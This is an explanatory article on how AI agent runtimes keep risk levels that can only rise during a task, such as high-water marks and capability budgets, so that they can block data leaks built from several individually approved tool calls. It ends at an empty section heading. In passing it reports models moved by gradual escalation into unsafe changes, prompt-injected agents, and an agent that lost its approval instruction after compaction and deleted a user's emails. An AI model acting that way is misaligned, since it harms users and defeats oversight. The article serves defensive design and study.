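# Risk levels that can only rise during a task: designing and judging them in AI agent runtimes

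## How a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to harm

A monotone risk state is a record of how sensitive or risky an AI agent's current task has become. The software that runs the agent keeps this record, and the recorded level can rise but not fall until the task ends. Engineers use it to guard against harm that checks on single actions tend to miss, where the agent takes several steps that are each acceptable alone but together break a rule.

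An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that read files, query a database, send email or run code. The model cannot operate the tools itself. It produces text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an email's recipient and message. A separate program, the agent runtime, receives the request, executes or refuses it, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) uses another common name for this program, the harness, and describes it as the control layer around the model. *HARDE* (2026) defines it as a stateful program, which means it can keep information across steps without the model writing or editing it.

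A task is the job a user gives the agent. A session is one continuous run of the loop just described, with shared conversation history and working data. In the simplest arrangement, one session holds one task.

The runtime can also enforce a safety rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an instruction in the model's prompt makes a violation less likely but does not prevent it. A check that every proposed call must pass can stop the call. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) puts such a check at the last point before a call takes effect and lets the decision depend on what happened earlier in the session.

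### A leak in three approved steps

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize the complaints in recent customer emails and send the summary to a consultant outside the company. The agent reads the emails, which contain names, addresses and order details, and saves notes to a working file. It then emails the consultant a summary that repeats some of the personal details. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a very similar case to explain how individually safe actions add up to a violation.

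A check that examines one step at a time approves all three steps, because the agent's job includes reading customer mail, the agent may write to its own working folder, and staff email outsiders all day. Only the last step is an outbound call, meaning a tool call that sends data outside the protected boundary. It breaks the rule only because of what the agent read two steps earlier, and the third check does not take that read as an input. Two tasks that end in the same call must therefore get the same verdict, so the company has to either refuse such emails in every task or allow them in every task.

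Checking the email before it goes out helps when the text contains something recognisable, such as a card number. It helps less when the model has paraphrased the data, or when the violation is a missing approval. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 risky workflows, each paired with a harmless twin that ended in the same action. An evaluator that received only the final action, with its arguments and visible content, caught 9% of the violations. One that also reconstructed the state of the workflow from the earlier steps caught 96%, and it still passed 94% of the harmless twins. With four other language models as evaluators, the share of violations caught ranged from 7% to 13% using the final action alone and from 88% to 97% with the reconstructed state.

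The 9% is low partly because Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no individual action revealed the violation. The better evaluator also had approval records and sensitivity marks, which a company has to create and maintain. On four weeks of logs from a deployed marketing agent, the gap between the two methods was still 49 percentage points, compared with 87 on the constructed cases. Among existing safeguards, a rule-based one that had access to all the earlier steps, but did not use them to work out the workflow's state, left 92% of the state-dependent violations in place. In practice, the runtime has to both keep a log and turn it into something that a rule can use.

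*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a monitor that inspects an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. The monitor's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.949 on the paper's synthetic test set, but 0.500 on the multi-step escalation cases when it judged one turn at a time.

### How often weaknesses span several tools

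*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools between them, by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for unsafe effects. The system searched the tools' code for dangerous operations, such as running a command, and worked backwards to the other tools whose output could reach them. It then ran the agents to check whether each path worked in practice. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these (83%) needed more than one tool.

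In their example, an agent must find a patch for a bug. It searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step fits the request, but together they let text written by a stranger run as a program.

The 83% is a share of the vulnerabilities ChainFuzzer found, not of incidents in use, and ChainFuzzer was designed to look for chains. A program built for a different purpose would probably find a lower share. The vulnerabilities it found also involve untrusted input reaching a dangerous operation, while the customer-email case involves private data reaching an outsider. In both, though, data obtained in one step is used harmfully in another. When Wu and colleagues switched off the component that finds chains, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities fell from 365 to 63, so testing tools one at a time would have missed most of them.

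### Gradual escalation and grooming

Gradual escalation means reaching a forbidden result through small steps, none of which a check refuses by itself. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a definition for conversations that one can measure. It has three conditions:

- the session as a whole violates a policy;
- the highest risk score of any single turn, computed from that turn alone, stays below the alarm threshold;
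- a score computed with the earlier turns in view does reach its own threshold at some point.

The last condition limits the definition to harm that is visible in the history, so a better record could in principle catch it.

Escalation does not require an attacker. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent on ordinary office tasks in a simulated environment, and all 100 of its runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation under their rules, compared with 3% to 4% of runs in debugging and system administration. The 100% is probably too high, because their classifier uses only the tool and the sensitivity of the file, so it cannot detect whether the agent removed sensitive details from an email before sending it. The difference between kinds of task is more believable, because communication work combines private data with a way to send it out.

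Grooming conditions an agent, or the monitor that watches it, with ordinary-looking exchanges so that a later harmful request seems normal. Mishra and colleagues use "behavioural conditioning" for a closely related process, in which repeated reframing moves a model from refusal towards compliance. The small steps in gradual escalation supply the parts of the harm, whereas those in grooming may only change how the model judges the request that follows. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses "grooming" differently, for both the resubmission of rejected work and harm split into pieces. A single malicious request differs from both grooming and gradual escalation because one message contains everything needed to refuse it.

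Bisconti and colleagues gave nine models office work that opened with harmless file edits and later included a risky request. The models made the unsafe change in 44.4% of the judged cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. These rates don't measure how much the harmless opening contributed to the unsafe changes. Research on attacks raises a similar concern. EPFL's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules* reports that the largest risks may come from carefully steered conversations rather than single malicious prompts.

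A record of which data and tools a task has used can help against grooming, even though it does not measure persuasion. If the runtime applies a fixed rule to the record, the conversation cannot influence the rule, however friendly it has been. The record helps less when a language model assigns the risk levels, because the same conversation may influence that model too.

### Three ways to lose track of earlier risk

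Many runtimes check each call against the agent's permissions and keep no history of earlier calls. Chitan (2026), in *Session Risk Memory (SRM)*, calls such checks structurally blind to harm that someone has spread over several compliant steps.

Other runtimes let the risk score decay, meaning that it falls as time passes or as the agent takes steps without new signs of risk. Chitan's remedy is a moving average that keeps 75% of the old score at each step, although a session that once crosses the alarm threshold stays flagged. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) gives each risk entry an expiry time because it treats raised risk as temporary.

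The remaining way is to let an agent earn back trust through good behaviour. *DynaTrust* (2026) rates each agent in a group by the evidence for and against it. A confirmed violation cuts the rating sharply. A long run of good interactions slowly restores it, but the passage of time alone does not.

Decay and recovery are reasonable when the question is whether an agent is reliable or whether an alarm was false. They fit badly when the question is whether customer data has entered the session, because waiting an hour or completing fifty well-behaved steps doesn't remove the emails from the model's context.

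### The state that cannot fall

The monotone risk state starts from that observation. It consists of labels. A label is a mark on data or on a session that says how secret or how untrusted it is. After each step the runtime combines the old state with the label of whatever the step brought in:

s(t+1) = join(s(t), label of the new step)

Here s(t) is the state before the step and s(t+1) is the state after it. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that covers both. If the levels are ordered, such as Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted, the join is the higher of the two, and the state is a high-water mark, the highest sensitivity level the session has reached so far. If two labels have no order, such as "customer data" and "payroll data", the join is a label that carries the restrictions of both.

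Suppose company rules require the runtime to refuse outbound calls once the state reaches Confidential. The task from the earlier example then runs as follows.

| Step | State before | Label the step adds | State after | Check on the step alone | Check that uses the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer emails | Public | Confidential | Confidential | Allow | Allow |
| Save notes | Confidential | Internal | Confidential | Allow | Allow |
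| Email summary outside | Confidential | None if refused | Confidential | Allow | Refuse |

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues built a reference implementation of this kind at Microsoft (*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, 2026), adapting its ordered labels from the 1973 Bell–LaPadula security model. In one of their scenarios, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries salary data marked Confidential and not for transmission. The query succeeds, but when the agent next attempts a cloud upload, the runtime refuses the call and ends the session. In another scenario, an agent touches only public data, and the runtime lets it post its summary to the messaging service Slack. A check without history could not allow sending in one task and forbid it in the other.

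Within one task, this update removes all three kinds of forgetting. The state is always the join of every label so far, so no early step drops out. Joining a lower label to a higher one returns the higher one, so neither quiet steps nor good ones can lower the risk level.

The state still retains only a summary, so ten confidential records produce the same state as one. A hundred Public facts remain Public even if together they identify a person, which Mishra and colleagues call aggregation leakage. The protection also lasts only as long as the task, so if someone splits work across two tasks, the second starts without the state from the first. Wu, Jia and colleagues call it a "per-trajectory reset" when safety state returns to a fixed starting value at the beginning of each run, and report that every single-run defence they know of works this way.

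The other main weakness is over-restriction. In security engineering, a taint is a label that stays with data, or with a session that has read the data, through later steps. A session-level taint covers everything the agent produces after reading the customer emails, including a summary with no personal details, so the runtime would refuse to send that summary too. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes session-level taint as sound, meaning it does not underestimate what an item may contain, but impractical for interactive agents because every item inherits the worst label in the session.

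### Two other uses of the word "monotone"

Writers on agent safety also use "monotone" for a chain of checks in which no later check can overturn a refusal. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a pipeline in which any deciding stage can change an allow to a block, but not the reverse. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a similar rule that the most restrictive verdict applies. Both guarantees cover only the verdict on a single action. A stage may carry estimates forward to the next action, but the guarantees do not prevent those estimates from falling. In the customer-email case, every check could approve every step, leaving no refusal for either rule to preserve.

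"Monotonicity" also describes delegation, where one agent hands part of its work to another. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a child agent's permissions, scope, budget and period of validity to fit within its parent's, and *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) uses "monotonicity" for the same limit on scope. This rule limits what a child may do but keeps no record of what any agent has done. A parent that may read customer mail and send email to outsiders can pass both rights to a child, which can then leak the data in three steps without having more authority than its parent.

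## Choosing what the state records and how levels combine

A monotone risk state should hold the facts that the runtime's rules depend on, so its designer starts from the rules. If the only rule is to refuse outbound calls after the agent has read Confidential data, one ordered secrecy level is enough. Adding a rule against changing live systems after reading text from strangers requires a second field, because a secrecy level does not show who wrote the text.

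Current designs mainly use four kinds of fact: how secret the data the agent read was, whether any of it came from an untrusted source, how powerful a tool the agent has used, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Each kind needs only as many levels as the rules treat differently. Extra levels take almost no memory, but someone has to choose a level for every file and tool, and any of those choices could be wrong.

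### High-water marks and lattices

Secrecy is the oldest of the four. ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system, which let many people use one computer at once, for sensitive government and military information. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), described a history that the system kept for each job. One part was a level, from Unclassified up to Top Secret. The other was a set of categories, up to 16 of them, that restricted access by project or subject area. Whenever the job opened a file, the system updated both parts:

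new level = max(old level, file's level)

new categories = old categories ∪ file's categories

The symbol ∪ means union, which contains everything in either set. If a job opens a Confidential payroll file and then a Secret customer file, its history becomes Secret with the categories payroll and customers. Weissman called this history the "high-water mark", after the ring a full bath leaves on the tub.

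ADEPT-50 used this mark to label new files automatically. Weissman reports that the method rarely labeled files too low, but tended to label them too high if they were created late in a job, when the mark had already risen. Over-restriction has therefore been a known weakness from the start.

Denning pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that, going by Weissman's description, the system also let a job with Top Secret clearance write into an existing file with a lower label, whatever the job had read before. The job could therefore copy a Top Secret file into an Unclassified one. The system kept a correct record but did not check it before that kind of write. An agent runtime has the same flaw if it labels every new file correctly but lets the agent paste text into an old shared document.

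Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a general mathematical model of a computer system that defined security and compromise precisely. Their first report did not separate reading from writing, and the well-known rule about writing came from later work. As Denning summarises the rule, each running program has a class. It may read only data whose class can flow into its own, and write only to places its own class can flow into. A program working at Secret therefore can't write to an Unclassified file, even if it has read nothing secret. A high-water mark starts low and rises only when the program reads something, which suits agents better because nobody knows in advance which files they will open.

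Denning's own contribution was to show what labels have to look like for any such scheme to be consistent. She starts with a finite set of labels and a flow relation, where A → B means that information labelled A may move to a place labelled B. The join of two labels, written A ⊕ B, then has to meet two conditions:

- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B;
- if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C.

Together, these conditions make the join of two labels the least restrictive label that covers both. By the second condition, any place that may receive two pieces of information separately may also receive them combined. A finite set of labels with such a join and a lowest label forms a lattice. In Denning's example, medical records may flow only to places marked for medical data, and a mixture of medical and financial records only to places marked for both.

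The order of the joins doesn't matter, so a runtime that handles several tool results at once can merge their labels in any sequence. A designer can also use several lattices side by side and join each one separately, which is how Denning describes ADEPT-50's levels and categories. Adding a field to the state therefore doesn't affect the existing ones.

Some rules concern combinations that no single level can express. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, discusses the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash identified and named, for consultants in the financial sector. The policy groups clients' data into conflict-of-interest classes, and a consultant may use data from only one client in each class. If Bank A and Bank B are in the same class, a consultant may start with either, but after reading Bank A's files may not read Bank B's. Brewer and Nash held that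 the Bell–LaPadula model cannot represent this policy correctly, but Sandhu enforces it with a lattice.

For an agent, the simplest version is a set of the clients whose data the task has used, plus a list of pairs of clients whose data must not be combined. The set only grows, so it is a monotone state. Once the task has used one bank's data, the runtime has to refuse to read the other's, before any outbound call and even if both banks' files have the same secrecy level.

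### A separate field for untrusted content

Secrecy and trustworthiness vary independently. Anyone may read a public price list, but only a few people should be able to change it. The Biba low-water mark policy, from the 1970s, applies the idea behind ADEPT-50 to integrity, meaning how far people can rely on data that others might have altered. After each read, a program's integrity level becomes the lower of its own level and the data's level. The program may modify only things at or below its new level, so a program that has read an untrusted file cannot change a trusted file afterward.

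This level falls where a secrecy level rises, but only because of how it is labelled. A runtime can instead record how *untrusted* the session has become, so that both levels rise and it can use a maximum for both fields.

Under this policy, a program can lose the right to modify files it needs and regain it only by being restarted, a drawback the policy's originator recognised. In an agent, one web search at the start of a task could prevent edits to a trusted configuration file until the task ends. Two levels, trusted and untrusted, may be enough for many rules, but a designer who wants to treat a known supplier's website differently from a stranger's email needs at least three.

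Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) shows how small a useful state can be. The rule is aimed at prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions and the model follows them. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

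If a request needs all three without a fresh session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. Meta presents this as a rule for designing agents, but an engineer can turn it into a runtime record by keeping three yes/no flags, setting each one when the agent first does what it describes, and refusing any step that would leave all three set.

In the customer-email task, reading the mail sets two flags, because the messages are private and outsiders wrote them. Sending the summary would set the third, so the runtime would stop and ask a person. Reading a payroll spreadsheet written by the company's own staff would set only the private-data flag, so the rule would not stop the agent from mistakenly emailing it to an outsider. Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats that the rule does not adequately cover. A company that worries about accidental leaks still needs a secrecy level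 with its own rule for outbound calls.

A communication flag that records past actions can also block safe ones. Meta says that an agent can safely browse the internet and then make a one-way switch to internal systems, provided that it can no longer communicate externally. A flag set by the earlier browsing would forbid that switch. The danger comes from communication after the private read, so it is better for the runtime to record the first two properties and test the third on each new call. The main exception is an earlier action with a lasting effect, such as a scheduled job that will send data later.

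### Combining tool policies before the session, and labels during it

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which Schneider and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the same kind of arithmetic twice. It combines the policies of all the tools an agent requests before any of them runs. During the session, it combines the labels of the data the agent actually reads.

Each tool's policy has six parts:

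- restriction levels (Allow, Restrict or Deny) for named controls from a US government security catalogue;
- the highest secrecy level of the data it handles;
- a yes/no ban on sending that data outside the organisation;
- the direction in which it moves data;
- the network zones where it may run;
- the longest session it permits.

For most parts, DSCC takes the strictest value that any tool declares. The tools needed for the customer-email task combine like this, using the policies in the published catalogue:

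| Part of the policy | File reader | File writer | Email sender | How DSCC combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy level | Confidential | Confidential | Internal | Maximum | Confidential |
| Ban on sending data outside | No | No | No | Maximum | No |
| Boundary-protection control | Not set | Not set | Deny | Maximum | Deny |
| Longest session | 48 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | Minimum | 24 hours |

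DSCC rejects this set of tools. None of the three policies bans sending data outside, but a separate rule rejects any combination that handles Confidential data and includes an outbound tool. The rule depends on what the tools *may* handle, so it applies even if the agent would have opened only public files.

The default "clearance" mode adds a second reason to refuse, because every tool's level must be at least as high as the combined level, and the email sender's level is only Internal. The alternative "taint" mode drops that requirement, so a lower-level tool may process Confidential data as long as the output keeps the Confidential label. DSCC blocks far fewer combinations in this mode.

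Network zones combine by intersection, which keeps only the zones that every tool permits. Schneider and colleagues give an example with three tools:

- tool 1 may run in zones A and B;
- tool 2 may run in zones B and C;
- tool 3 may run in zones A and C.

Tools 1 and 2 share zone B, tools 2 and 3 share zone C, and tools 1 and 3 share zone A, but no zone permits all three. DSCC therefore rejects the full set, although a reviewer who checked the tools two at a time would have approved it.

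Schneider and colleagues call intersection the only operator that produces failures of this sort, but their own rules seem to allow another cause. In taint mode, DSCC rejects a chain if it contains an outbound tool, handles data above Public, and has a boundary control set to Deny. If three tools each meet a different one of those conditions, every pair passes but all three together fail. This would not happen with the tools in their catalogue, where every outbound tool has its own control set to Deny, but another company's catalogue could differ, so it is safer to compute the result for the whole set than to rely on checking pairs.

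Because DSCC uses only maximum, minimum and intersection, adding a tool can tighten parts of the combined policy or leave them unchanged, but never relax them. This shortens reviews, because someone adding a tool can compare it with the existing combined policy instead of going back through every tool that produced it.

The session record is much smaller, with only a secrecy level and a flag for whether transmission is banned. When the agent opens a file or queries a database, the runtime looks up the item's label and sets each field in the session record to the higher of its current value and the label's value.

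With four levels and two values for the ban, the record has eight possible states. The ban is "sticky", so once any item turns it on, it stays on for the rest of the session. It is a separate field because two items at the same level can need different treatment. An internal planning document and a salary table may both be Confidential, but a company might ban transmission only for the salaries. The separate field also means that whoever writes the labels has to set the ban correctly as well as the level, since DSCC's runtime guards test the ban rather than the level. Neither field records untrusted content, so this state guards against leaks but not against an agent following a stranger's instructions.

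### Permissions that shrink

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, turn the record the other way round. Each value, such as the contents of a file or the result of a tool call, carries a budget, which is the set of things the agent may still do with it. An entry in the budget pairs an operation with a scope, for instance sending to addresses that begin with a certain prefix, or writing files under a certain folder. When tool *t* uses the values x₁ to xₖ to produce an output y, the runtime computes

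B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

B is a value's budget, Pass(t) is the largest budget the tool's output can have, and ∩ is intersection. In the paper's example, an agent may only display salary data to the user, but may display public news and send it over the web. A summary that combines the two gets the smaller budget, so the runtime displays it but blocks the agent from sending it.

Before any call with an outside effect, the runtime identifies which values contributed to the call's arguments and checks that all their budgets permit it. Jiang and colleagues prove that, unless someone grants an explicit exception, the runtime allows a call only if the starting budget of every source behind it permitted that call. This follows because each step only takes intersections, and an intersection cannot contain anything missing from one of its inputs. The result holds only for data movements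 that the runtime can detect and for budgets that people have set correctly.

This is still mathematically one of Denning's lattices, because a set of permitted uses that shrinks by intersection carries the same information as a set of forbidden uses that grows by union. Suppose customer emails may go to the support system but not the accounting system, and invoices may go to accounting but not support. Neither is "more secret" than the other, so a single ordered scale can't represent both rules. With *m* independent destinations there are 2ᵐ possible sets of permissions, so ten destinations would need 1,024 distinct labels to cover every case, whereas a budget needs ten yes/no entries. Budgets can also cover trust, because a company can give web pages a budget that doesn't include running commands.

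The language model complicates keeping a budget for each value because once salary data is in the model's context, the runtime cannot determine which later sentences the data influenced. An answer can reveal salary information without including any figures, such as a "no" when a user asks whether anybody earns above a certain amount. Denning described the same problem in ordinary programs, where a variable's value can reveal the condition that decided whether the program changed it.

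Jiang and colleagues deal with this by keeping a budget for the whole context, which shrinks whenever a value enters and applies to every later call. After the agent has read the salaries, even an unrelated note inherits the display-only budget. ChainCaps therefore behaves much like a session-wide monotone state, with a detailed list of permissions in place of a level, and can over-restrict in the same way. On a set of difficult legitimate tasks, resetting the context budget at task boundaries cut false alarms from 45% to 20%.

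Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones. It reduced the attack success rate from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, while the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. Most of the remaining failures involved scripts or shell commands whose effects the runtime couldn't fully observe. On replayed recordings of GPT-5.1 attacks, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% and a single-label scheme blocked 16.1%, but Jiang and colleagues built that scheme themselves as a simplified model of a rival system.

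Label quality affected the results more than the choice of model did. When experts wrote the files that describe each source and tool, ChainCaps blocked every attack in that part of the evaluation. With naive descriptions, it blocked 27.3% of attacks, and the agents completed only half of the legitimate tasks. A simple state with reliable labels is therefore probably better than a detailed one with guessed labels.

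### Tool strength and reversibility

Dhodapkar and Pishori include the other two kinds of fact in SafetyDrift. Their state has three fields: the most sensitive data the agent has read (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels), and whether its actions are fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible. That makes 60 combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order until one matches, turn each combination into a risk level. The rules amount to this table:

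| Most sensitive data read | Reading only | Writing files | Running code | Using the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or Public | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Internal | Safe | Mild | Mild | Mild |
| Sensitive | Mild | Mild, or Elevated if irreversible | Elevated | Critical, or Violated if irreversible |
| Credentials | Elevated | Elevated | Critical | Critical, or Violated if irreversible |

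The rules treat "None" and "Public" data alike, and fully and partly reversible actions alike, which leaves at most 32 distinct cases among the 60 combinations. Three of the twelve rules are also redundant, because without them a later rule would give the same answer. This is harmless, but it shows how easily a scale can acquire levels that no rule needs.

The data and tool fields use a maximum. The reversibility field doesn't. After each step, the runtime replaces it with the reversibility of that step alone. Suppose that the customer emails count as Sensitive, and that the agent looks at its working folder after sending the summary:

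| Step | Data | Tool | Reversibility | Rule that matches | Computed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer emails | Sensitive | Reading only | Fully reversible | 10: sensitive data | Mild |
| Save notes | Sensitive | Writing files | Fully reversible | 8: sensitive data and file writing | Mild |
| Email summary outside | Sensitive | Network | Irreversible | 2: sensitive data, network, irreversible | Violated |
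| List the working folder | Sensitive | Network | Fully reversible | 4: sensitive data and network | Critical |

The last step is harmless, but it lowers the computed level from Violated to Critical even though the consultant still has the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori prevent this by separately making Violated permanent, which protects only the top level. If an agent that holds sensitive data makes an irreversible change to a file, the level rises to Elevated, and a reversible step can then bring it back to Mild. Their estimated table of moves between levels contains no such drop, so it was at least uncommon in their runs, but the rules allow it.

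Taking the maximum of reversibility stops the level from falling, but it can also create a false violation. Suppose an agent sends a harmless email to confirm a meeting and then reads customer mail. The maxima are Sensitive, Network and Irreversible, which the rules classify as Violated, although no customer data has left. The existing update can also produce a false violation. It would rate the same agent Critical after the read, and then Violated as soon as the agent irreversibly deleted a local file.

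A better repair is to judge each call when the agent proposes it. The runtime compares the call's destination and reversibility with the data the agent has already read. If a violation goes through, the runtime sets a latch, a switch that stays set until an authority outside the agent clears it. Tool strength and reversibility then mostly describe the next call, while secrecy and trust describe the past. A designer might still record past irreversible actions, for example to limit how many an agent may take in one task.

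Accuracy at predicting an agent's next move is a poor guide to which fields to keep. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed the data field, their model's accuracy at predicting the next state rose by 7 percentage points, to 80.9%. In their tasks, agents that read sensitive data nearly always moved on to stronger tools immediately, so the tool field already contained most of the predictive information. They still kept the data field because without it the rules could not tell apart running code on public data and running code on credentials.

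### What the summary leaves out

Any summary treats two histories alike if they end in the same state. For example, suppose one agent reads customer emails, sends them outside and then lists a folder, while another sends a harmless email and then reads the customer emails. SafetyDrift's three fields end as Sensitive, Network and Fully reversible for both agents, but only the first has leaked anything. The permanent Violated level distinguishes them because it acts as a fourth field.

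Dhodapkar and Pishori also measured how much earlier risk levels help predict the next state once the current level is known. A model that used only the current level predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding one more raised it to 83.6%. The earlier levels therefore contained useful information that the current level did not, but a monitor that also used the previous level caught no more violations on their test set.

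The alternative is to let rules use the whole history. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information shared across the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action violates the policy. Among the examples are a rule that a check for personal data must come before any access to such data, and a rule that a high-risk agent needs human approval before acting externally. An information barrier between two departments works like the two-bank case above, except that several agents may be involved, so the record of who has read what has to sit in Σ.

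These policies depend on the path, which can run to thousands of steps for some agents, but the runtime doesn't have to reread it at every step. The paper proposes keeping a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps. It correctly describes this summary as exact for all its example policies, because each one needs only a maximum, a count, or whether something has happened. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments with it.

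Like a monotone risk state, the value that records an approval changes in only one direction, from no to yes, but this change makes the runtime *less* strict. As written, the approval rule requires only that an approval appear somewhere in the path. A person could approve an email to the consultant, and the agent could then read the payroll and send it elsewhere under the same approval. A field that never goes backwards helps only if a higher value can never lead to a more permissive decision.

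A stricter rule would require an approval that names the recipient and comes after the most recent sensitive read. The three values above are not enough to check this, because they don't record what the person approved or whether the approval came after the read. Also recording the approved recipient and whether sensitive data has been read since the last approval would be enough.

A designer can check for such gaps by looking for two histories that produce the same state but that some rule should treat differently, either at the next action or after the same further steps. If such a pair exists, the state lacks a field. Otherwise, the state leads to the same decisions as the full history. This search covers only the rules already listed, and rules change, so it makes sense to keep the complete log as well. If someone adds a rule later, the runtime can then use the log to compute the new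 field for tasks already under way.

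## Placing the update and the check in the agent's loop

The runtime updates and checks the state after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists seven points in an agent's loop where a runtime could step in, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. The runtime's last chance to prevent an action is when the call leaves the system. After that, it can only try to undo the action, which is impossible for some outbound calls, such as sending an email.

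The basic procedure is short:

```
when the model proposes a call:
    lock the task's state
    find the labels of everything the call would read
    find out whether the tool is outbound
    next = join(state, those labels)
    if the rules forbid this call in state next:
        record the refusal, unlock, return a standard message
    save next as the task's state
    run the call
    label anything the call wrote with next
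    record the call, its labels and next
    unlock, and return the result to the model
```

The rules apply to the state the call *would produce* because a single call can both read data and send it out. If an upload tool takes a salary file as its argument, the state may still be Public when the agent proposes the call, and a check against that state would allow the upload.

The runtime saves the new risk level before it runs the call, so a crash partway through can leave the saved level too high but never too low. If the read then fails, the agent loses some freedom because of data it never received, but this is less harmful than saving a level that is too low.

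Sometimes nobody can know the label in advance, for instance when a database query might return any row. For a call that only reads, the runtime can label the result and raise the state before passing the result to the model. For a call that also sends, the runtime has to assume the highest label the query could return. If it can't find a label, it should refuse.

The rule can also depend on who can read the information, not just on whether a call is outbound. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) allows a call to send information only if everyone who can read the channel is also allowed to read that information. A summary of customer emails could then go to the support manager but not to the outside consultant. The paper leaves replies to the user unchecked, which is reasonable in a private chat, but a reply in a channel that outsiders can read needs the same check as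 any other outbound call.

### Why the state cannot live in the conversation

An engineer could store the state as a sentence in the model's context, such as "this session has read Confidential data, so do not email outsiders". When a conversation grows too long, many runtimes compact it by replacing the older turns with a short summary, which might omit that sentence.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how compaction affects whether models follow rules. A model received a rule, worked through a series of harmless turns, and then received a request that broke the rule. Seven models never broke the rule while it was fully visible. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The violation rate was 38% when the summary dropped the rule and 0% when it kept it. Violations rose most for company-specific rules,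 by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for actions that models tend to refuse anyway. A label written into the same text would pass through the same summariser, though Chen tested only rules.

This has also happened outside a laboratory. Summer Yue, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and started deleting emails.

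Chen's remedy is to restore the rule to the context, word for word, after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% in the main tests. But when a later message, falsely presented as the operator's, cancelled the rule, violations occurred in 17% of runs, or 10% when the rule included a note that conversation text could not override it. Chen concludes that closing this gap requires a channel for authority outside the text that the model reads. A field in the runtime's storage provides one. The runtime can still tell the model the current level so that it doesn't plan steps that will fail, but that copy has no effect on the check.

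The field also has to survive restarts. If the runtime crashes after the agent has read the customer emails, then reloads the saved conversation with a fresh state at Public, the emails are back in the context and the agent may send them. The state therefore needs to last at least as long as any saved copy of the conversation. If the runtime finds a conversation without its state, it should assume the highest level.

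### What the procedure guarantees

Let *L* be the highest level at which the rules permit outbound calls. Let h(t) be the true sensitivity of everything the task has read after *t* calls, and s(t) the recorded state. The guarantee requires that the runtime intercept every call, that labels never understate sensitivity, and that the agent be unable to write the state. Under these conditions, s(t) ≥ h(t) at every step.

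- **Start.** Before any call, the task has read only the user's request and its attachments. The runtime sets s(0) to their label, so s(0) ≥ h(0).
- **Refused call.** Suppose s(t) ≥ h(t) and the runtime refuses the next call. The agent reads nothing new, so neither side changes.
- **Allowed call.** Suppose instead that the call runs and reads data of true sensitivity *d*, labelled ℓ. Labels never understate, so ℓ ≥ d. Then s(t+1) = join(s(t), ℓ) ≥ join(h(t), d) = h(t+1).
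- **Between calls.** Only the runtime writes the state, and it only applies joins, so the state cannot fall.

By induction, the state is always at least as high as anything the task has read. An outbound call runs only if the state it would produce is at most *L*, so when one runs, nothing the task has read, including anything that call reads, is above *L*. Once the agent has read something above *L*, the runtime refuses every later outbound call. The same argument holds for labels with no single order if "at least as high as" means "covers".

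The starting value is easy to get wrong. Schneider and colleagues let an administrator supply a starting label for a session's input data, but default to Public when the label is unknown. If a user pastes a salary table into the request under that default, the state starts too low and the first step of the proof fails.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. It shows by induction that, under its own policy, data labelled Secret never reaches an outside host, however long the run. Like the proof above, this one covers a simplified description of what the agent does, so its value depends on whether that description matches the real system.

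### Where the premises fail

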